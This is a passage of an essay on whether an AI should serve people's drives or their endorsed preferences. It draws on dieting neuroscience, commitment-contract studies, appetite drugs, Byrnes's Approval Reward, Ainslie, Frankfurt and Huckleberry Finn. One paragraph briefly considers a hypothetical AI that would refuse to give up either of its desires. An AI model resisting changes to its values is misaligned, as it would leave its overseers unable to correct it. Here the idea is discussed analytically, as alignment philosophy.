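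People may meet less temptation when they pursue a goal because they want to, rather than because they feel they have to. Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues (2015), in *Saying "No" to Temptation*, found that wanting to pursue a goal helped by making other things less tempting, and did not seem to help by increasing self-control.

Overrides are an incomplete guide to the preferences people endorse. Suppose two women both want to eat less cake. One has thought about it carefully and is fully convinced, so she takes a longer route home that avoids the bakery, and she rarely thinks about cake. The other is following her sister's advice without much conviction, and she struggles with temptation outside the bakery every evening. The second woman overrides her appetite far more often, but the first has the better-considered preference. A system that looked for endorsed preferences only where people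 struggle would miss the first woman's preference, although it could learn about it by asking why she takes the longer route.

### What happens when a dieter refuses food

*Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009) tested the idea that the brain combines considerations such as taste and health into a single value for each option, and that self-control changes how much each consideration counts. This differs from the idea that one brain system produces an appetite, such as a desire for cake, and a separate system produces the higher-order preference that overrules it.

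The researchers recruited 37 dieters, who rated 50 foods for taste and separately for health. For each dieter, the researchers picked a reference food that the dieter had rated neutral on both. The dieters then lay in a brain scanner and chose between the reference food and each of the others, knowing they would have to eat what they had picked in one of the trials. About half often turned down tasty foods that they considered unhealthy. The rest mostly chose by taste.

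In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low at the front of the brain, rose and fell with how much people valued the food, judging by their choices. In those who showed self-control, this activity reflected both taste and health, while in the others it reflected only taste. A second region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), was more active when people used self-control, and its activity correlated with that of the vmPFC. Hare and colleagues took this to mean that the DLPFC adjusts the value signal.

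A simplified version of the idea gives each food the value

*V* = *w*ₜ*T* + *w*ₕ*H*

where *T* and *H* are its ratings for taste and health, and *w*ₜ and *w*ₕ are the weights a person gives them. Suppose the man outside the bakery rates cheesecake 2 for taste and −1.5 for health, and that going without it is worth zero. In the morning he gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 1.5, so the cheesecake is worth −0.25 and he walks on. In the afternoon he gives health a weight of only 0.5. The cheesecake is now worth 1.25, and he buys a slice. He likes the taste equally at both times and knows equally well that it is bad for him.

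A researcher could estimate both sets of weights from his choices, but the equation would not show which set he approves of. His regret suggests he approves of the morning's weights, but the equation doesn't include regret. Even those weights might come from fear of being laughed at rather than from reflection.

The experiment therefore counts against a simple picture in which reason and appetite have separate value systems that compete for control. But it does not show that people lack second-order preferences. A dieter's judgement that health should matter more could cause the DLPFC to increase the weight it gives to health. Hare and colleagues did not ask their participants which desires they wanted to act on, so their results fit both this explanation and one in which health is just another thing people want. The correlation between the two regions also does not show whether one was controlling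 the other.

Later research suggests that the brain may have more than one value signal. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society about a follow-up study, Rangel contrasted changing the value signals in the vmPFC with activating a competing valuation system. In that study, *Cognitive Regulation during Decision Making Shifts Behavioral Control between Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Value Systems* (2012), Hutcherson, Plassmann and colleagues asked people to strengthen or weaken their cravings while they chose foods. Activity in both the vmPFC and the DLPFC reflected the value of the food. When people tried to weaken their cravings, the DLPFC signal had more influence on their choices.

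This is closer to the two-system picture, but both signals reflect how much the person wants the food, not how much she wants to want it.

Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness and Tastiness Are Processed*, tracked how people moved a computer mouse as they chose between foods. On average, taste began to influence the movement about a fifth of a second earlier than health did, and people whom health influenced sooner showed more self-control. Someone who grabs a chocolate bar at the till may therefore have chosen before her concern for her health had any effect, so her choice doesn't show that she weighed the two and decided her health mattered less.

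### Commitment devices

If a person's behaviour under temptation is a poor guide to what she endorses, it may help to look at what she does beforehand. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that restricts or penalises a person's own later choices. Someone who expects her desires to stay the same has no reason to accept a contract that can only cost her money. If she accepts one anyway, she seems to expect a desire that she would rather not act on.

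This looks like direct evidence of a second-order preference, but it could also reflect two first-order preferences held at different times. A man may want his future self to exercise, but when the time comes, he may want to stay in bed. The earlier preference need not be the more thoughtful one. If he signs up for a year of dawn swimming while drunk on New Year's Eve, his later wish to stay in bed may be more sensible.

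Experiments on three kinds of contract show how difficult the evidence is to interpret.

| Contract | Share who accepted | Share of those accepting who failed | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking within six months (Philippines) | 11% | 66% | The smoker's own deposits |
| Visit the gym at least 12 times in four weeks (United States) | 49% | 35% | $80 they could have had unconditionally |
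| Save in regular instalments (Philippines) | 27% | 55% | A penalty chosen in advance |

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes the smoking contract. On the island of Mindanao, bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered a savings account to a randomly chosen group of 781. Anyone who opened one could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. At the end, those who passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

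Only 83 smokers signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Compared with smokers who turned the account down, they were more likely to say that they wanted to quit and that they already avoided places that made them want to smoke. We would expect this if the contract appealed to people who had a second-order preference and knew it would be hard to act on.

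But among smokers who were offered an account and said they wanted to stop at some point, only about one in eight opened one. About 72 per cent of those who refused the account had said they wanted to stop. Some may have lacked the money, distrusted the bank or correctly expected to fail. Turning down a commitment device is therefore very weak evidence that a person is content with his habit.

The offer did help some people. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave the smokers a surprise test. Those who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom roughly 9 to 15 per cent passed, depending on how the researchers treated people who were not tested. No money was at stake by then, so the people who had quit because of the offer were not simply avoiding a fine.

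Bank staff visited most clients every week to collect deposits, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the offer's effect came from these visits and how much from the money. A man who would be embarrassed to tell the collector he was still smoking is under some social pressure, though he chose to invite it.

### Committing to opposite things

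The gym study gives a stronger reason to be careful. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues asked 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they visited the gym a certain number of times in the next four weeks. About 64 per cent chose the conditional payment when it required at least 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12, and 32 per cent when it required 16.

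The researchers also offered participants $80 on the condition that they visited the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these contracts, and nearly half of those who had committed to reaching a given number of visits also committed to staying below it. These people can't have wanted both contracts as a way of controlling themselves, so acceptance of the contracts to exercise more is weaker evidence of widespread demand for help with exercising than it first appears.

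Carrera and colleagues checked whether confusion or inattention explained the results. Participants did not seem to confuse the two contracts, because those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were likely to fulfil the first kind and unlikely to fulfil the second. Excluding people who failed attention tests barely changed the results. The researchers think many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt some pressure to accept them.

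The contracts still changed what people did. When they received the 12-visit contract, participants who had wanted it made about 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have, and those who had not wanted it made about four more. Paying almost anyone $80 to go to the gym would have had a similar effect, so an increase in exercise after someone signs a contract doesn't show that she signed it because she understood her own weakness.

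Carrera and colleagues also had a better measure of whether people wanted to change their behaviour. Suppose a woman expects to visit the gym eight times. If she cares only about the money, an extra dollar per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would give up $10 for the incentive, she seems to be paying $2 for the extra push to exercise. On average, participants valued the push at about $1.78 for each additional visit.

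To explain why people need a push, the researchers used a model in which everyone discounts future benefits when they compete with immediate drawbacks. They estimated that participants valued the later health benefit of a visit at $9.66 and expected to count 84 per cent of that when deciding on the day whether to go, but actually counted only 55 per cent.

For example, getting to the gym one day might be as unpleasant as losing $7. In advance, the woman thinks the visit is worth it, since the benefit of $9.66 is more than $7. She also predicts that she will go, because she expects to value the benefit at 84 per cent of $9.66, or about $8.11, when the day comes. But on the day she values it at only $5.31 and stays at home. She knew she had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. If she had signed a contract that depended on this visit, she might have lost her $80.

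Some participants received accurate information about their past attendance and a warning that the gym's members tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them willing to pay more for the push to exercise but less likely to accept contracts for more visits. The information seems to have strengthened their wish to exercise while making them doubt that a contract would get them to the gym.

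That result matters when testing whether a preference survives fuller information. If a woman cancels a gym contract after learning how often she goes, an AI should not conclude that she no longer cares about exercise. She may care more than before and have realised that the contract would mostly cost her money, in which case her preference for exercise has survived even though her preference for the contract has not.

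### Commitments that cost people money

The researchers estimated that people who chose the gym contracts were worse off by about $8 to $19 on average, judged by their own long-term preferences. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found evidence of similar mistakes in saving, where the temptation is to spend money.

Her study covered 913 people from low-income areas of Mindanao. A local bank offered some of them an account that required fixed deposits every week or two towards a goal they chose, such as school fees or house repairs. They also chose the penalty for defaulting. Offering this account raised savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos, about three days' wages.

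But 55 per cent of those who opened the account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos each. More than half of the defaults happened immediately after the opening deposit, so few of these people had saved anything more. If bad luck were the main cause, we would expect more of the defaults to come later, as people fell ill or lost jobs. John thinks it more likely that many had chosen penalties too small to make them keep saving.

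People who were inconsistent about money and seemed to know it were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. The people most at risk knew they had a problem but underestimated it, like the woman who expected to go to the gym. John warns, however, that people who fail to complete a contract are not necessarily worse off, since they may benefit from having tried. A smoker who forfeits his deposit but now smokes half as much might think the money was well spent.

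A commitment can thus express a preference a person endorses and still serve it badly. An AI assistant that enforced every contract its user signed would have helped the bank collect penalties from people who wanted to save. A better assistant might ask a man opening such an account how his last attempt at saving had gone, and suggest a plan he was more likely to keep. It would treat the contract as evidence of what he was trying to achieve, but would still have to find out whether he really wanted to achieve it.

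### Drugs that reduce appetite

Commitment devices discourage people from giving in to an appetite without changing the appetite itself, but some drugs now change it directly. GLP-1 agonists, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), mimic a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They make the stomach empty more slowly and act on parts of the brain that regulate hunger. Doctors first prescribed them for type 2 diabetes and now also prescribe them for obesity.

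GLP-1 drugs have become common very quickly. In a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults said they were taking one. This includes people who take one for diabetes and might be happy with their appetite, so the poll does not show that one in eight wanted to feel less hungry.

The drugs reduce cravings as well as how much people eat. In a trial published in Diabetes, Obesity and Metabolism, Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. While taking semaglutide, the participants felt less hungry, had fewer food cravings and found it easier to control their eating. Many users say they no longer have constant thoughts about food, which they call "food noise".

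Suppose the man outside the bakery starts taking such a drug. He no longer wants the cheesecake, and he walks past in the afternoon as easily as in the morning. If he took the drug because he was tired of giving in to his hunger, he had a second-order preference and changed his first-order desire to match it. Stanovich's smoker hoped to change his desire in the same way by joining a quitting programme.

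Another man might take the same drug only because he wants to look slimmer at his brother's wedding. He has no opinion about his hunger, and he would take a drug that had the same effect on his weight without changing his appetite. The two men would look identical in a pharmacy's records. An AI system meant to help them in future would have to find out what each man hoped the drug would change.

Stopping these drugs is common and just as hard to interpret. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025, JAMA Network Open) studied about 125,000 American adults with overweight or obesity who had started a GLP-1 drug. Within a year, 47 per cent of those with type 2 diabetes and 65 per cent of those without it had stopped. Common reasons include price, nausea and other side effects, and changes in insurance coverage. In the KFF poll, about half of the people who had taken these drugs said they were difficult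 to afford.

Hunger usually returns when people stop taking appetite-suppressing drugs. If a woman's insurer stops covering the drug and she starts eating as she did before, she may still want to eat less and be looking for a cheaper way to do it, even though her behaviour suggests she has changed her mind. An AI would serve her much better by helping her find one than by recommending restaurants.

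Someone else might be able to afford the drug and have no side effects, but stop taking it because he misses looking forward to dinner. Like the person Watson described, he would have found that he values having an appetite as well as the food that satisfies it. He could not easily have known this in advance, because he had never been without an appetite. He may go back to resisting cheesecake on some afternoons and eating it on others, and prefer that to not caring about it.

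## Whether endorsed preferences come from drives too

A woman on a diet has dinner with friends and refuses dessert, although she is still hungry. She says she cares about her health and does not want her appetite to run her life. She seems to have the kind of preference that premise 2 requires, since she has a view about which of her desires should prevail, and that desire does prevail. But suppose she holds that view because everyone she admires is slim and talks about discipline. Then she may have learned years ago to think of hunger as something to resist because she wanted their approval, and the same wish may have overcome her hunger at dinner.

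If all endorsed preferences come from drives, premise 2 contrasts two things that are the same. A designer who wanted an AI to serve people's drives could say that the dieter, the monk and the smoker who quits were each following a drive, even though they thought about it first.

### Approval Reward

In *Social drives 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets out a detailed version of this view. He treats the brain as having a reward function made up of dozens of innate signals, which mark pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and so on. He thinks some of these signals depend on how other people feel about us. We feel good when someone we like or admire pays attention to us and seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. He calls this *Approval Reward*. The term is imprecise because it covers a loose cluster of the thoughts and situations that set off an innate drive,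 as *Social drives 1* explains.

Suppose a boy has an older cousin who loves running. The cousin is delighted to see him run, and the boy feels wonderful. The next day the boy runs alone, imagines his cousin watching, and feels a fainter version of the same pleasure. Soon he starts to think of himself as a runner. This thought feels good too because, according to Byrnes, thinking about oneself usually involves some sense of how one looks to others. The boy comes to see his desire to run as part of who he is, but he sees his desire to stay in bed as laziness.

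In Byrnes's example, a person likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends praise the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will think of the walks as what he really wants and of the books as an addiction. If they admire learning, he will blame the walks on restlessness. Byrnes expects him to use willpower against the desires he doesn't regard as his own, and to remove them with drugs or therapy if he could.

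In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse are mostly, though not exclusively, the ones that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. Friends can't read minds, but a person's own reward function can respond to what he is thinking.

This is different from saying that people are vain. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines a man who greatly admires an honest friend. He would love the friend's approval but does not want to get it by a trick. The trick would please the friend later, but while planning it he imagines the friend being appalled. Byrnes reminded one reader of Adam Smith, who thought people want to deserve praise as well as receive it.

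### The other route to a second-order preference

Byrnes contrasts this with another way someone might come to approve of a desire. Wanting something mainly makes you more likely to get it, so if getting it is good, wanting it is good too. A woman who wants to cure cancer has a reason to go on wanting to, because she would stop working on it if she lost interest. Byrnes thinks that if all second-order preferences came from this reasoning, they would naturally line up with first-order ones. But people often want sweets and wish they didn't, so he looks for another source.

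However, people want more than one thing. A smoker who hopes to see her grandchildren grow up can work out that her craving makes this less likely, and for that reason wish she didn't have it, whatever her friends think of smoking. In a footnote about AI systems, Byrnes considers a similar case, in which a system that wants both X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y. He tentatively doubts that it would make the change, because it would judge the change by both desires. Suppose the system has ten hours to divide between two projects, and it values the result at the sum of the logarithms of the hours spent on each. It does best by spending five hours on each. It would refuse to lose either desire, because it would then spend no hours on that project, which its present values rate as infinitely bad.

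By the same reasoning, the smoker's craving gives her a reason to wish she cared less about her grandchildren, because then she could smoke in peace. Few people seem to wish for that, so we still need to explain why she sides with her health against her craving. Byrnes would say that the people she admires take that side. David Hume and the psychiatrist George Ainslie suggest explanations that don't depend on other people.

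### Calm passions and long-range interests

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone cannot oppose a passion, because it tells people only what is true and how to get what they want. When reason seems to defeat a passion, he thought, another passion has actually done so. He distinguished *violent* passions, such as anger at an insult, from *calm* ones, such as the love of life or kindness to children, which cause so little agitation that people mistake them for reason. Calm passions can still be strong, and Hume thought that strength of mind consists of calm passions prevailing over violent ones. On this view, the smoker's concern for her health feels like a judgement because it is calm, while her craving feels like something that happens to her.

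But calmness is a poor sign that a preference should override others. A man may feel calm contempt for foreigners all his life, and a mother who feels violent terror when her child runs into the road would not want to be without that terror.

Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains inner conflict by timing. He argues that people discount a future reward steeply when it is close and more gradually when it is far off. If a reward of size *A* is *D* days away, its present value is

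*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Suppose *k* is 1, a dessert is worth 5 to the dieter when she eats it, and refusing it brings a benefit worth 9 a day later. Three days beforehand, the dessert is worth 1.25 to her and refusing it is worth 1.8, so she plans to refuse. When the waiter brings it, the dessert is worth 5 and refusing it only 4.5, so she eats it. Her preference switches six hours before the meal.

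This helps explain why the smoker sides with her health. Her long-range interest in it prevails most of the time, so she has hours to throw away her cigarettes or book a doctor's appointment. When her craving prevails, it does so for only a few minutes, during which she wants a cigarette and has no time to plan how to care less about her lungs.

Ainslie describes the will as a kind of bargaining between these successive preferences. The dieter may see tonight's choice as a precedent, expecting that if she gives in now, she will give in tomorrow too. Suppose she believes that whatever she chooses tonight, she will also choose on the next two nights. The three desserts are together worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 = 9.17 to her, and the three refusals are worth 4.5 + 3 + 2.25 = 9.75, so she refuses. A single scale of value is enough to explain her refusal, as it was for the dieters' brain scans, without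 a new desire or a separate faculty of reason.

A long-range interest can also prevail over a short-range one without the person's endorsement. Ainslie warned that the rules people make for themselves can become compulsive. A miser may be unable to buy a winter coat because doing so would break his rule about saving, even though he can no longer say what the money is for.

### Whether endorsement follows the audience

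Unlike Hume's and Ainslie's accounts, Byrnes's predicts that what a person wants to want will change if she comes to admire different people, even if her appetites and information stay the same.

Some evidence fits the idea that endorsed preferences come from drives too. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, but a teenager can copy someone's clothes without having a view about which of her own desires should prevail. In the German study of everyday temptations, people gave in less often when others were present, which shows that company affects resistance but not that it affects what people approve of.

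A reader's comment on Byrnes's later post is more relevant. The reader had deliberately replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character type he chose himself. He then felt proud of acting in his own interest, which had almost never happened before. This is one man's report about himself, and he called the result a mess. It also doesn't explain why he chose that character. He must have had some reason, and it can't have been the approval of a character he hadn't yet chosen.

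The Catholics who took perpetual vows against the advice of family or friends are weaker evidence against Byrnes's theory than they seem, because many also had encouragement, and a believer may care most about what God thinks. Byrnes allows the admired person to be Jesus or a cartoon character. He also grants that people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. These allowances make his theory fit more cases, but they also make it hard to refute, because we can nearly always think of somebody who would have approved.

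Other readers made similar complaints. One said they could not tell what the theory predicted that rival theories did not. Another questioned Byrnes's claim that someone saving for a car usually feels good about it right away, out of pride, and suggested that the pleasure might just come from progress towards a goal. Byrnes replied that approval is only one of many drives, and that a hungry person may make an elaborate plan to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it.

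The neuroscience is also conjectural. Byrnes suggests that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, distinguish friends from enemies and help produce Approval Reward. He says nobody has identified them yet, to his knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about how people come to care about social norms. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the theory that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list several other candidates, including reinforcement learning and the brain's tendency to reduce errors in its predictions. Approval Reward is not specialised for rules, so Heyes's objection does not apply to it directly. But children might learn to value approval because the adults who approve of them also feed and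 protect them. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, because concern for approval appears early in life and people can't switch it off even when they know nothing depends on being approved of.

Sociopaths would be a better test. Byrnes believes they feel little or no Approval Reward but get hungry like anyone else. If he is right, they should seldom wish they wanted different things, though they would still have to choose between things they want.

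Another test would change the facts and keep the audience the same. Suppose the dieter's doctor tells her in private that her diet is thinning her bones. Her friends don't know this and still admire her. If her endorsement simply follows their approval, she should keep endorsing the diet. If she decides that the diet was a mistake, something else must have changed her mind. Byrnes could answer that she imagines how her friends would react if they knew. But then the news about her bones changes her view, and imagining her friends is only her way of thinking about it.

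### When admired people are wrong

Approval may be only one influence on what people endorse, but it helps to explain how they come to hold the harmful higher-order judgements that Stanovich warned about. Frankfurt's account does not rule out such judgements.

For example, suppose a fifteen-year-old girl joins an online group whose members praise one another for not eating. At first she skips lunch to have something to post. A year later, she is ashamed of her hunger and wishes she never felt it. She sincerely wants her desire to be thin to override her hunger, and every day it does, while she gets more ill. If we judged her only by whether she acts on the desire she wants to act on, we would think she was doing better than a girl who eats lunch and regrets it.

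Readers of *Stanovich on CEV* discussed how to recognise such cases. One asked how to distinguish a real second-order preference from a belief that it is good to have one. A man who says he wishes he didn't want to smoke may only have learned that smokers are supposed to say so. Another reader suggested asking whether smoking is in fact bad, and whether people with that preference tend to do well. Somebody replied that "bad" and "do well" depend on values, so these questions are only a start. They would still help the girl, who thinks the others in the group are healthy and happy, because she could find out that several are in hospital.

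The problem would grow if AI systems served whatever people wanted to want. A celebrity who made a million fans ashamed of sleeping late would also change what their AI assistants did each morning. A system would need some way to tell whether its user had thought about the idea or only picked it up.

### Genes without wishes

Talk of rebelling against the genes makes the difference between drives and reflection look sharper than it is. The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked such talk in *Gene-juggling* (1979), soon after Dawkins made it popular. She objected that genes cannot be selfish, because only something with a self can have self-interest. Dawkins had already said in his book that genes have no conscious aims, and in a reply published in 1981 he explained that biologists define selfishness by its effects on survival, not by motives. His reply answers her complaint about the word "selfish",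 but not her objection to the moral he drew.

Dawkins urged us to understand our selfish genes so that we could act against them. Midgley pointed out that he never explained who "we" are, if our genes have formed everything about us and we can still turn against them. She also asked how anyone could think of building a generous society without already having some kindly feelings.

Midgley thought that such feelings were part of human nature, and that other social animals have them too. Animals look after young that will never repay them. Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees approach an animal that had just attacked them and hold out a hand for a reassuring touch. If Midgley is right, a tired father who gets up to comfort a crying baby is still following his nature, because the affection that overcomes his wish to sleep is as natural as that wish.

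Midgley was equally scornful of memes. She argued that culture does not come in units, and that explaining a dance by how the dance itself benefits ignores what dancers get out of it. But Stanovich's warning does not depend on memes. The girl in the online group learned a harmful judgement from people she admired, and we can say so without supposing that the judgement spread for its own benefit.

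It would also be a mistake to conclude that everyone is secretly seeking approval. Midgley quotes Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who noted that if we called satisfying any affection self-love, no creature could act from any other motive. We would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his advantage from one who ruins himself for a friend. The man who admires his honest friend may feel a glow of approval whenever he tells the truth, and this may explain why he values honesty, but he still values honesty itself.

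### What an origin can settle

Even if endorsed preferences grow out of drives, they may still have more authority than hunger. A woman might have taken up the piano at seven to please her aunt. At sixty, long after her aunt's death, she plays every evening and can explain what she loves about it. She has no reason to give it up just because she began for her aunt's sake.

The origin of a view does matter if it means that a person would hold the view whether or not there were good reasons for it. A reader raised this worry about Byrnes's imagined approvers, asking what would correct them if they approved of the wrong things. The girl who starves herself has this problem, because the admirers she imagines will go on praising her however ill she becomes. Her preference is suspect because nothing corrects it, and it would be just as suspect if she had reached it by pure reasoning and then refused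 to reconsider it.

Someone who favours endorsed preferences cannot dismiss hunger on the grounds that it evolved, since the ability to reflect evolved too. If evolved origins disqualified both drives and endorsed preferences, an AI would have no human values to learn. A sceptic might accept that conclusion, but it gives a designer no reason to choose drives over endorsed preferences.

The two do differ in what can change them. Hunger responds to some information. It fades after a meal, and a person who has been sick after eating oysters may lose his taste for them. But reading a blood test result or the small print on a packet does not change hunger. Approval Reward seems to have the same limitation. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. You may know that the spider can't get out and still feel anxious. In the same way, someone may feel ashamed of something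 he knows nobody will ever discover.

A person's judgement can change as soon as she reads the test result. She can also check whether it is consistent with her other judgements, which she cannot do with a drive such as hunger. A woman who thinks it greedy to eat for pleasure may notice that she sees nothing greedy in listening to music for pleasure. She then has to find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind about one of them.

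Byrnes could point out that people may check their judgements only because their friends admire open-mindedness. But a chemist who repeats an experiment mainly because her colleagues despise carelessness will still find out if the first result was wrong. Her willingness to accept an unwelcome result is what matters, and some people who take pride in having an open mind lack that willingness.

Premise 2 therefore needs rewording, because it cannot require that something other than a drive prevailed. A better version would require that the person acted on a preference she had considered in light of relevant information and her other preferences, and would give up if it failed further checking. This is a matter of degree, and fewer overrides will meet the requirement than the original premise suggested, because people often resist an appetite without much checking.

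The new wording also allows someone to endorse an appetite. The man who stopped taking his appetite drug had tried life without hunger and decided he preferred to feel hungry. The girl in the online group has a second-order preference against her hunger, but she has not examined that preference and might not keep it if she did.

The woman who refused dessert could be in either position. Suppose she learns that her friends have never noticed what she eats and don't care. If she then orders the cake, she was mostly after their approval. But she may keep refusing because her last blood test showed she was close to diabetes, and plan to reconsider after the next one. She might still enjoy a friend's compliment on her willpower.

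## When reflection gets a person's values wrong

People sometimes think hard about a feeling, decide to overrule it, and are wrong to do so. A student may persuade herself to stay on a course that makes her miserable. A boy raised among slaveholders may conclude that he has a duty to betray a friend. These cases count against premise 3, which holds that when an endorsed preference conflicts with a drive, the endorsed preference better represents what the person values.

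Premise 3 is about what a person values, which may differ from what is right. A cruel man may value cruel things, and an AI that learned this would be correct about him. Some objections to the premise show that people can be mistaken about their own values, while others show only that an AI should not help with everything a person values.

### Why a desire about desires should count for more

Watson objects that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and his objection applies to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The addict's wish not to be moved by his craving only adds to "the number of contenders", and he might not care whether it wins. A third-order desire would not help, because he might not care about that one either.

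Frankfurt had seen this problem in 1971. He answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires, after which no question about them remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary if it meant only that the person refuses to go any further.

Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's later attempts to answer Watson. One attempt compares reflecting on a desire to checking a sum. A shopkeeper adding up the day's takings can always check the total again, but she has good reason to stop once two attempts agree and she expects a third to agree too. Similarly, a smoker who has thought about his craving and finds no remaining conflict has a reason to stop thinking about it. In 1992 Frankfurt added that a person is *satisfied* with a desire if nothing in him tends towards changing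 his condition. This ends the regress because satisfaction is the absence of restlessness rather than a further desire.

But if the shopkeeper misread a receipt, she will get the same wrong total every time she adds up the receipts. The girl whose online friends praise her for not eating may keep checking her wish to be thin by consulting those same friends. Satisfaction can mislead in a different way. A depressed man may have no wish to change his life because he has stopped imagining a better one.

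Disowning a desire can also do harm. Peeters recounts Velleman's discussion of Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought the Rat Man became ill because he tried to disown his hatred, and that Frankfurt was recommending much the same effort to anyone with mixed feelings. Frankfurt replied that a person can reject a desire without hiding it from himself.

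Frankfurt still thought that a desire needs its owner's acceptance before it has any claim on him. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he imagines suddenly wanting to kill the son he loves. He thinks this desire would give him a problem to deal with but no reason to kill his son, not even a weak one outweighed by love. This is persuasive about murderous impulses, but hunger and loneliness are different. A woman who rejects her loneliness as childish may still have a reason to see her friends.

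Frankfurt also says that the unity of a free will is "purely structural", so it implies nothing about what the person wants. He explains what people have reason to do by what they cannot help caring about. His main example is life, which he thinks people love "presumably as an outcome of natural selection". On this view, evolution gave people some of the concerns that have the most authority over them.

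Other philosophers look at how a second-order desire came about. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls this the procedural approach, in contrast to Frankfurt's structural one, and argues that both have difficulty explaining how people attribute autonomy to one another. Another answer, from Watson, is that a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, because she can't step outside all of them at once. Stanovich's image of sailors repairing their boat at sea makes a similar point. If an endorsed preference has a better claim than a drive, it is because the person has checked it against her other values, not because it is about another desire.

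### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

Even a preference that fits a person's principles may be worse than the feeling it opposes. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode from Mark Twain's novel in which Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him, because he believes that Jim belongs to a woman who never did Huck any harm and that he is helping to rob her. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white. He thinks he has been weak and done wrong.

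Bennett points out that Huck can say why he ought to give Jim up but never thinks of an argument for protecting him. Only sympathy stops him from turning Jim in. If Midgley was right that people and other social animals share such feelings by nature, then sympathy is an evolved drive, and in this case it guided Huck better than his conscience did.

Heinrich Himmler's case had the opposite outcome. Himmler ran the Nazi concentration camps, and in a speech to SS generals he praised them for taking part in mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett takes this as evidence that Himmler had a morality, though a wicked one, and that he saw sympathy for his victims as something duty required him to overcome. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this conflict, but he kept acting on his principles.

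Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, seems to have felt no inner conflict. He taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will not pity them. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tormented nobody. If the absence of conflict gave a preference its authority, Edwards's approval of hell would have more authority than Himmler's policies did. The absence of conflict may show that a person holds a view firmly, but it isn't evidence that the view is good.

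A defender of premise 3 can reply that Huck has not reflected much. He grew up in a place where nobody questioned slavery, and Bennett says that Huck cannot or will not think abstractly. When his conscience and his feelings conflict, he gives up on morality and decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time", without asking whether his conscience might be wrong. If he had talked to people who opposed slavery, he would probably have sided with his sympathy. If so, his conscience was an untested opinion, and his endorsed preference would have been to help Jim.

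The reply is less convincing for Himmler, who had heard objections, including from his own doctor, and explained why he rejected them. More reflection might not have changed his mind. But premise 3 implies only that his considered view represented what he valued, which may well be true. It does not imply that he was right. His case shows that an AI serving endorsed preferences would need limits to protect other people, whatever its user endorsed.

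Bennett advises using sympathy to check one's principles. He thinks the poet Wilfred Owen did this when the suffering he saw in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But sympathy can also be wrong. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may want to hold the child close and send the doctor away. Principles help in such cases, and when a person is too angry or miserable to sympathise with anyone.

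Frankfurt's later work helps to explain why Huck's failure to act is informative. He says that a person may judge that he must do something and then be unable to bring himself to do it, and he counts some of these incapacities as part of being rational. But people can also recoil when they shouldn't, as Stanovich's supporter of inclusion does at the sight of a disfigured person. Someone who can't carry out her own judgement has a reason to reconsider it, but she may find that it was right.

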